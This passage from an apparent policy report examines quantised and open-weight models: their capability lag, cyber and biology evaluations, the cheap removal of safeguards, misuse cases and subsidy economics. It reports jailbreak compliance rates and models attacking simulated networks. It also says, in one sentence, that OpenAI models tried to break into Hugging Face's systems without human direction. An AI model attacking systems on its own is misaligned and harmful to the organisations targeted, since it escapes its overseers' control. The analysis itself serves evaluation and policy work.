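A model can also work differently after quantisation even if its score doesn't change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 16-bit and 4-bit coding agents 115 competition problems and let them run their programs and fix mistakes. No agent became significantly less accurate at 4 bits. Before quantisation, the smallest agent solved 17 problems across three rounds without testing its code. After one kind of quantisation, it solved none that way, but it made up the difference by running and revising its programs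 more often. The agents solved only 5% to 14% of the problems even at full precision, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The largest agent's score did fall, from 13.9% to about 11%.

Quantisation reduces models' performance more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that the performance of 4-bit versions fell by up to 23% on average with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. The insurance firm's claim letters are much shorter, but an agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of its actions.

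Users who don't write in English may also get a worse model than the test scores suggest. Marie and Fujita tested translation between English and 55 languages. With one common 4-bit method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.3 points when translating from French and 9.7 when translating from Malayalam. At 2 bits, a Qwen model of the same size lost about 2 points translating into French or Japanese and 17 into Bengali or Malayalam. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that a small quantised Qwen model scored 3.6% in Hindi and Yoruba on a test where guessing would score 10%. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) recovered 70% to 83% of the loss from 3-bit quantisation in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean by applying a correction for each language.

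The evidence on how quantisation affects safety behaviour is mixed. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. In another, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The third model did not change significantly, and a different 4-bit format had little effect on Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

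Kaya concludes that someone has to compare each quantised copy with its original. This is awkward for laws that put duties on the original developer, because a developer can test its own model thoroughly and still know little about a stranger's copy. Quantisation may also undo some safety work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. These shifts matter little for deliberate misuse, though, because, as Kaya points out, someone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

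### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit at 4 bits on one consumer graphics card, costing less than US$2,500, lagged behind the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to the best models in each group and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was about 7 months on tests of graduate-level science and of general knowledge and reasoning, 6 months on a combined index, and 12 months in a ranking based on users' preferences. In July 2025, LG released a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% on the science test, one point below OpenAI's o1 the previous December.

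Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate also assumes an 8,000-token cache, which is small for a reasoning model, and relies on published test scores, many of which probably come from the full-precision model rather than the 4-bit copy that fits on the card. This last problem is probably small for models of around 30 billion parameters, since they lose little performance at 4 bits.

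Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. That is plausible for answering exam questions but less certain for long, complicated tasks, which the four measures hardly cover.

Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the estimate. Its *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to late 2026, has newer figures for open models of any size (about four months behind as of May) but none for models that run on a single card.

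*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a test from May 2026, is a partial substitute. It compared 16 open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 30 tasks, most of which required looking things up and acting on the results. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 passed 60.0% of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. Gemma 4 came out about eight months after GPT-5, so the lag on these tasks was still within Epoch AI's range. On the hardest group of tasks, which required planning under several constraints, GPT-5 passed 10% of runs and Gemma 4 passed none. Even those tasks allowed only ten steps, so the results provide little evidence about work that lasts for days.

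Yang and Armour's October 2026 study shows what different machines can now run. It compares cheap and expensive hardware, but it includes no closed models, so it can't be used to measure the lag behind them. Each score is an average over seven tests for the strongest group of reasoning models newly on a machine's efficiency frontier, where no other model scored as well for less energy. The scores tend to be too high because the researchers adjusted them for answers that ran over the length limit.

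| Memory for the model | Machine | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | One RTX 5090 gaming card | 78–84 |
| 96 GB | One RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | 85–88 |
| 512 GB | A server with eight H100s | 86–90 |

On these tests, the server's advantage over the gaming card is small. The comparison may understate what the card can do, because the models in the first two rows had 16-bit weights. IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite model needs the workstation card at 16 bits, but a 4-bit version fits on the gaming card. However, several models score near the maximum on these tests, which makes it hard to distinguish the best models from the good ones, and the largest open-weight models were too big for the study.

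It is unclear whether the lag will stay this short. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from mid-2026, by late 2027, and called this prediction conservative. Taken literally, it implies a lag of about 18 months behind GLM-5.2, which itself trails the best closed models. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

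Memory has also become more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a market survey in which contract prices for memory chips rose 80–90% in one quarter, into early 2026. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is a major manufacturer, expects the shortage to last until 2030. Cards with more memory may therefore be slow to fall in price, which would make quantisation more valuable.

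### One copy or a thousand agents

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Those few chips can run one copy of the model, or a few dozen conversations at once. Searching thousands of programs for flaws, or running a fraud operation in which agents write to victims around the clock, takes many times more chips.

Yang and Armour's measurements allow a rough estimate of the hardware needed to run a thousand agents. A server with eight H100s produced 71 to 190 tokens a second when handling one request at a time. Fully loaded, it produced about 11 times as many on average, or very roughly 800 to 2,000. A thousand agents each writing 100 tokens a second would therefore need 50 to 125 such servers, or 400 to 1,000 chips. At an assumed US$2 an hour per chip, that would cost US$19,000 to US$48,000 a day.

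Few people have that many chips of their own. Most would have to rent them or buy the model's output from a provider, and either would leave a record. Barnett similarly argues that if dangerous uses need a lot of extra inference, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and authorities could monitor those clusters. For now, the evidence of such use is mainly in companies' billing records.

It also has gaps. A patient user can run ten agents for a hundred days instead of a thousand agents for one day, or split the work among several cloud companies. Some harmful tasks don't require large scale. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn a published browser security fix into a working attack for about US$1,000. The hardware requirement also keeps falling. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of inference about 3-fold a year. If that continues,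 the thousand agents would need only a tenth as many chips after about two years.

Local users also miss out on economies of scale. A data centre can read a model's weights from memory once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time. Handling requests one at a time on the eight-chip server took 6.6 times as much energy per token. This gives people with heavy workloads a commercial reason to use a provider, although someone determined to avoid monitoring may accept the extra cost.

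### Which subsidies help people run models locally

Cloud subsidies like Canada's give recipients remote access to chips rather than the chips themselves. Barnett favours cloud access on security grounds, arguing that governments should restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote remote access, which keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that authorities can track.

An equipment grant like the insurance firm's pays for a local user's main expense, the machine itself. In Yang and Armour's rough comparison, hardware with the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000 cost US$24,000 to US$34,000 at resale prices, while its electricity cost US$500 to US$1,700 a year. A public programme that halved the energy use of AI chips would save a local user much less than a grant that paid half the purchase price. Many firms could afford hardware at the gaming-card level without help.

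Support for chip development matters to people who run models locally mainly if it makes memory cheaper or puts more of it on each device, because memory limits which models they can run at all. Of the British programmes, the work on edge inference is more likely to do this than ARIA's data-centre racks.

Inference software can help either group. Programs that combine many customers' requests mostly help providers, since a single user rarely has enough requests to combine. If Doubleword halves the government's costs that way, its method will do little for the insurance firm. Better quantisation, or a smaller key-value cache, helps anyone who downloads the software. How much difference new public money would make depends partly on who paid for the existing quantisation methods.

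Cloud credits can still have an indirect effect. Quantisation-aware training takes significant compute, and a start-up could use a public award to train a good 2-bit version of a large open-weight model. If it then published the weights, people with ordinary graphics cards could run a model that previously needed a workstation.

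## Open-weight models: who uses them and what they can do

The insurance firm can run a quantised model in its office only because a developer published the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that once weights are published, people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines, so the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

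Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They call release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already published. After release, the developer can no longer see patterns of abuse or trace a case to its source. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one may never install it. Anyone who removes the model's safeguards can also share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to remove them.

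A licence can forbid some uses of a model, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The licence for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. According to TechInformed, those terms do not apply to internal use. Moonshot may therefore learn which large companies host its model, but not who runs it in-house.

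Kimi K3 also shows how little time there can be between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot has since published the weights. It can still tighten the safeguards on its own servers, but no longer for every user, because it cannot change copies that people have downloaded.

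Governments face the same limit. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a rule could stop future releases, but copies already abroad would keep working.

### Open models above and below the compute thresholds

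Anyone can download and run Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, both of which are above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold.

Several stronger open models came later and took less compute. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

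| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 and nearly as high as GPT-5, yet its training compute was little more than half the European threshold. A regulator who looked only at compute would flag GPT-4 but miss Kimi K2.5. Its developer, Moonshot, may have needed less compute partly because it drew on other companies' models, since it is one of the developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. Newer and larger open models, such as Kimi K3, may well be above the threshold.

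### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the capability lag between open and closed models range from about three to ten months. They include Epoch AI's averages and official evaluations of single models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open model when it was released in June. An informal 2026 analysis of 17 tests separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

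| Measure | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Informal analysis, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Informal analysis, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 |
| CAISI, mixed tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, mixed tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
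| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag is four months by this test, and six if the open model must have the higher score outright. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

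The increase from three months to four does not show that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI calculated its earlier estimate somewhat differently, and that estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag also varied a lot over that period. It briefly disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

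Whether developers have seen the test questions makes a bigger difference. The informal analysis measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across all the tests, the lag was about twice as long when the questions were private, probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily for well-known tests or let test questions slip into the training data.

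CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set of tests, which it fixed in advance, the model was eight months behind. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on public graduate-level science questions, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

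Another possible cause is poor hosting. Testers with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's servers and use another company's copy of the model, which may be badly set up and score lower than it should. Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model on servers it rented and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. Some private tests are also not completely private. At least one closed developer had access to part of a test, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

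For ordinary work, open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by six to ten months rather than three or four, though the evidence is thin. Few tests use private questions, and even those resemble exams more than jobs. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so comparisons with their released models understate how far open-weight models trail the leading laboratories.

All these figures measure how long open models took to reach levels they have already reached, so they leave out any lead that closed models still hold. A measured lag of six months is therefore only a rough guide to when open models will match today's best closed model.

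### What open models can do in cyber tasks

Estimates of the lag on cyber tasks are closer together, at four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

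AISI also tests models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was released at about the same time and was not at the cyber frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. A model that stops partway may lack the cyber skill for the next step or may lose track of a long plan.

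A month later, Kimi K3 got further, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, if someone directs it to and it already has access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

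A separate test measured whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious result, in 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in about 20. In tests by the security company Irregular, Kimi K3 similarly had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges, though it completed long attacks in another set where GLM-5.2 had completed none.

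Lyptus Research compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human would need. It estimates that open models trail by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that the task length the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, the figures imply that at any given time open models can manage attacks about half as long as the best closed models can.

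In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then brought some of the biggest gains AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat them. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer was reporting that the newest open model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The claim calls for some caution because American developers compete with Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI says its index draws on about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model builds attacks, so the index covers only part of what an intruder has to do.

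Defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws, but getting the repairs to users may be the slowest step. GLM-5.3 built its browser attacks, for about US$1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Those fixes showed the model where to look for flaws.

Open models can also make attempted attacks cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated network cost about US$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, US$46 with GLM-5.2 and US$1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

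### Refusals and biology

Tests of whether an open model refuses harmful requests measure how it behaves as released. They set only a lower limit on how easily someone can misuse it, as CAISI points out, because anyone who hosts the model can remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

Even as released, GLM-5.2 was inconsistent in what it refused. It turned down most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, including those that used known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building an attack without an openly malicious purpose. Such requests look much the same whether they come from a criminal or a security researcher, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders.

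GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right. The results are therefore evidence of weak safeguards, but they do not show whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

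General science scores suggest that open and closed models differ little in knowledge. On the graduate-level questions, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 91%, Mythos Preview 93% and GPT-5.5 96%. If so, refusals and monitoring account for more of the difference in what a malicious user can get from open and closed models. But exam questions do not test whether someone can carry out laboratory work, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. AISI also warns against applying its cyber result, a gap of four to seven months, to other fields.

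### Who runs open models, and where

Download counts are an obvious but poor measure of how much open-weight models are used. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that new models spread quickly. But an automated system may download the same files many times, and a single download can serve a company with thousands of employees. The site also doesn't track copies made after a download.

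The House investigation has better evidence about a few companies. Over seven months in 2026, the two committees collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese open-weight models. According to the committees' report, they do so because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees say the developers can charge so little partly because Chinese state funds and subsidised compute help cover their losses.

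Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least US$5,000 in computing and operating costs, and it estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer, so spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, as the lawmakers observed. DoorDash's count also leaves out model families on which it spent less than US$5,000, and a small office's workstation might cost less than that too.

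The committees chose these three companies as examples, so one cannot infer from them how common such use is. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product whose customers may not know where the model came from.

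Where a company runs a model determines who else could see how it is used. Airbnb's Qwen models run on a US service provider's infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a small news site's summary of the House report. The provider could see the requests if it operates the model for Airbnb, but perhaps not if it only rents out the machines. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, sees nothing in either case. The committees welcomed that because it substantially reduces the risk of user data going straight to China, but it also means that Alibaba, which knows the model best, cannot notice misuse.

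No provider can see how a company uses a model on its own machines, and there appears to be no published figure for how open-model use divides between hosts and private machines. The newest models are more likely to run on hosts because of their size. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 44 gaming cards. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models is therefore concentrated among people with a lot of compute and technical skill. That protection fades with time, since in 2025 models that fit on a single gaming card were only about 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A capability that today needs a rented server, and so leaves a customer record, may a year or so later run on an office computer where no provider can see it.

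### Misuse and defence

The most serious reported case comes from South Korea, where someone breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access through its own servers, so the model's name alone does not show whether a provider could have seen the attack. It is also unclear how much the model contributed, since an attacker who can break into several banks may already have been skilled.

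Offenders also use closed services. Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, has used AI, most of it closed, to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Closed models are usually better, and users do not need their own hardware to run them. Providers can refuse requests or close accounts, but they evidently do not catch everyone.

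If someone uses an open model for a fraud that a closed service would also have helped with, open release made little difference to the harm. Open release matters most for people whom a provider would have refused or stopped, and for long projects that a provider would have had time to notice. Anthropic's chief executive has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", though he suggested that developers should test all powerful models for safety, not just open ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the argument follows from the loss of monitoring, which Z.ai's own framework also acknowledges.

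According to Tse and colleagues, defenders can inspect and adapt open models, run them on their own infrastructure while looking for flaws or responding to an attack, and depend less on a few closed providers. They can also keep confidential data in-house. Safety researchers need the weights for some kinds of work, including some of AISI's own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models tried to break into Hugging Face's systems without human direction, and Hugging Face had to use open models to help defend them. Its staff used GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, though it took real effort. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, has also released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

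Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both points are plausible, but for different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a large model during an attack. A hospital with old software and a small technical staff would get little from the same model, while an attacker could use it against the hospital immediately.

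Counting known cases can't show whether misuse is more common on providers' servers or on private machines, because the chance of discovery depends on where the model runs. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, but if investigators learned of 20% of the misuse on providers' servers and 1% of the misuse on private machines, and the two kinds were equally common, there would be twenty known cases on servers for each one on a private machine. Discovery also depends on the kind of harm. A bank that suffers a breach can examine its systems and may recover the attacker's tools, but a fraudulent insurance claim written with a local model may contain nothing to show that the writer used a model, let alone which one.

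Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating that as evidence of safety. Large disasters are hard to hide, so their absence is evidence about models that people have had for some time. It is much weaker evidence about smaller crimes, or about models as capable as GLM-5.3, which have been available for only a few months.

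## How much public money adds to what would happen anyway

Under the contract that the Cabinet Office announced in December, Doubleword has 18 months to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If the market price of a given quality of answer keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall about 47-fold over the same period without public money. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because part of the market's fall comes from smaller models catching up with larger ones. Doubleword aims to make any given model cheaper to run, so its saving could add to the market's. But hitting the target wouldn't by itself show that the contract made AI cheaper than it would otherwise have been.

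Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the subsidy. A subsidy speeds up the spread of capable AI only if it produces a gain that others can use, that reaches them sooner than private or foreign developers would have supplied it, and that improves a capability that matters for oversight. A start-up that uses a grant to train a private model for scheduling dental appointments gives others nothing to copy. A university lab that publishes a method two weeks before Google publishes the same one makes it available only two weeks sooner. A model that writes better Romansh than any other may be new and useful, but it has little to do with the reasons lawmakers set compute thresholds.

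### Public and private spending over the same period

Governments announce totals for several years, while companies report by the quarter, so comparing headline figures overstates public spending relative to private spending. Canada's fund of C$1 billion (about US$720 million) is a fourteenth of the nearly US$10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the fund runs from December 2024 to March 2030, so it averages about US$34 million a quarter, and Anthropic spent nearly 300 times that amount in the one quarter.

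Annual spending is harder to estimate for the British programmes. The hardware plan (£1.1 billion), the Sovereign AI programme (£500 million), ARIA's Scaling Compute (nearly £100 million) and the call for open-source models (up to £40 million) add up to about £1.7 billion, though some of that money may be counted more than once. ARIA does not give an end date for its programme. If the government spends the full £1.7 billion over four years, that is about US$580 million a year at US$1.33 to the pound. Adding Canada brings the total to roughly US$700 million a year.

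OpenAI committed to about US$50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Five technology companies expect capital investments of up to US$828 billion that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026).

| Spending | US$ billion a year |
|---|---|
| British and Canadian programmes, rough estimate | 0.7 |
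| Anthropic's compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | Close to 40 |
| OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 | About 50 |
| Capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX in 2026 | Up to 828 |

The rows overlap because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from companies in the last row, which also includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the public sum is less than 2% of what Anthropic alone spends and less than 0.1% of the five companies' investment. The gap is also widening. Four of the five companies invested more than US$210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Anthropic has committed US$895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with US$70 billion due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO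 filing*, 2026).

Total compute spending is a fair comparison for Canada's fund, which pays for compute, but a poor one for ARIA, which pays people to invent cheaper hardware. Companies seldom disclose how much they spend on such research, but Nvidia's whole research and development budget was US$12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, almost 400 times ARIA's assumed US$33 million a year.

Spending shares are only weak evidence about who causes progress, since some valuable ideas cost very little. GPTQ, a standard quantisation method, can process a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on a single chip. Academic researchers also publish most of their findings, while a company may not. A pound of public spending could therefore reduce other people's costs more than a pound of private spending.

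These sums leave out China, and the House committees do not say how much state money and subsidised compute Chinese developers receive. Since those developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, Chinese public money may well contribute more to unmonitored use than all the British and Canadian programmes together. This inference depends on whether the companies would have published the same models without state help.

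### How much time a subsidy can save

Suppose the cost of a given level of performance falls g-fold a year, and a subsidy produces a k-fold saving that everyone can use at once. If nobody else would ever have found that saving, every later fall in cost arrives earlier by:

time saved in years = ln k ÷ ln g

This is how long the market would have taken to produce a k-fold saving by itself. The table gives the result in months for the slower and faster rates of progress described earlier.

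| Lasting gain shared with everyone | At 3-fold a year | At 6-fold a year | At 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 1,000-fold | 75 months | 46 months | 32 months |

Halving inference cost, which is Doubleword's target, equals about three months of progress if prices are falling 13-fold a year. Cutting training cost 1,000-fold, which is ARIA's target, equals nearly four years of progress at 6-fold a year. Because ARIA wants cheaper hardware, its target is better compared with the total fall in cost from algorithms and hardware together. That is about 8.4-fold a year, which reduces the figure to three years and three months. In every row, the same invention saves less time when the rest of the field is moving faster.

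These are upper limits, because other people are looking for the same savings. If a private company would have found a 1,000-fold saving 18 months later, the subsidy brought it forward by at most 18 months. If commercial chips would have delivered the first 100-fold anyway, the subsidy added only the last 10-fold, which equals 15 months of progress at 6-fold a year. ARIA sought a research team to track its moving baseline. A record of how fast commercial hardware improves could serve as a rough guide to what would have happened without the programme, though the programme's published results may themselves influence commercial designs.

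High-risk research also usually fails. A 5% chance of saving nearly four years averages out to ten weeks, but the programme would usually change nothing and occasionally change a great deal.

Other subsidies may add many small improvements instead of one large one. If they raise the yearly rate of progress by a share s (measured in logarithms), then a K-fold fall in cost comes earlier by:

time saved in years = (ln K ÷ ln g) × s ÷ (1 + s)

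At a rate of 6-fold a year, a 100-fold fall takes 939 days. Subsidies that made progress 1% faster would bring it forward by about 9 days, and subsidies that made progress 5% faster would bring it forward by about 45 days. If the British and Canadian programmes contributed to progress in proportion to their share of the five companies' investment, they would bring the fall forward by less than a day, but there is no reason to expect contributions to be proportional to funding.

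The calculation is simple, but the result depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured: how much of a particular gain would not have happened without subsidies, and how much subsidies change the overall rate of progress. Defensible guesses give answers ranging from a few days to a few years. Past cases can at least narrow that range.

### Who paid for the published methods

Much of the software that makes models cheap to run is free, and academic researchers wrote a lot of it. Their papers name their funders and compare the new methods with earlier ones, and those comparisons give some idea of how close other people were to the same result.

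The compression method GPTQ is the best case that public money made a difference. Its paper, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges support from the European Research Council, the EU's supercomputing programme, a Swiss research programme and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. It names no private funder, though one of the four researchers worked partly for a start-up, Neural Magic. The method rounds a model's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. Earlier methods that needed no retraining kept very large models accurate only down to 8 bits per weight, so GPTQ roughly halved the memory such models needed.

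GPTQ's advantage over plain rounding at 4 bits varied from model to model. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Quantising the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM raised its perplexity from 14.59 to 14.75 with GPTQ and to 15.00 with plain rounding, so anyone could have got most of the benefit without the new method. For Meta's OPT-66B, plain rounding raised perplexity from 13.36 to 225.66, which made the model useless, while GPTQ raised it only to 13.81. At 3 bits, plain rounding ruined both BLOOM and the largest OPT model, while GPTQ did only modest damage.

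Researchers at Microsoft and at the South Korean company Naver had published quantisation methods for large models before GPTQ. Two months after GPTQ, Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington found that simpler 4-bit methods worked well if the software rounded weights in small groups. By March 2023 a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, had released llama.cpp, a free program that used little more than grouped rounding to run 4-bit models on laptops. For a user like the insurance firm, GPTQ's head start therefore looks like two to five months. It was probably longer for very large models and for 3-bit copies.

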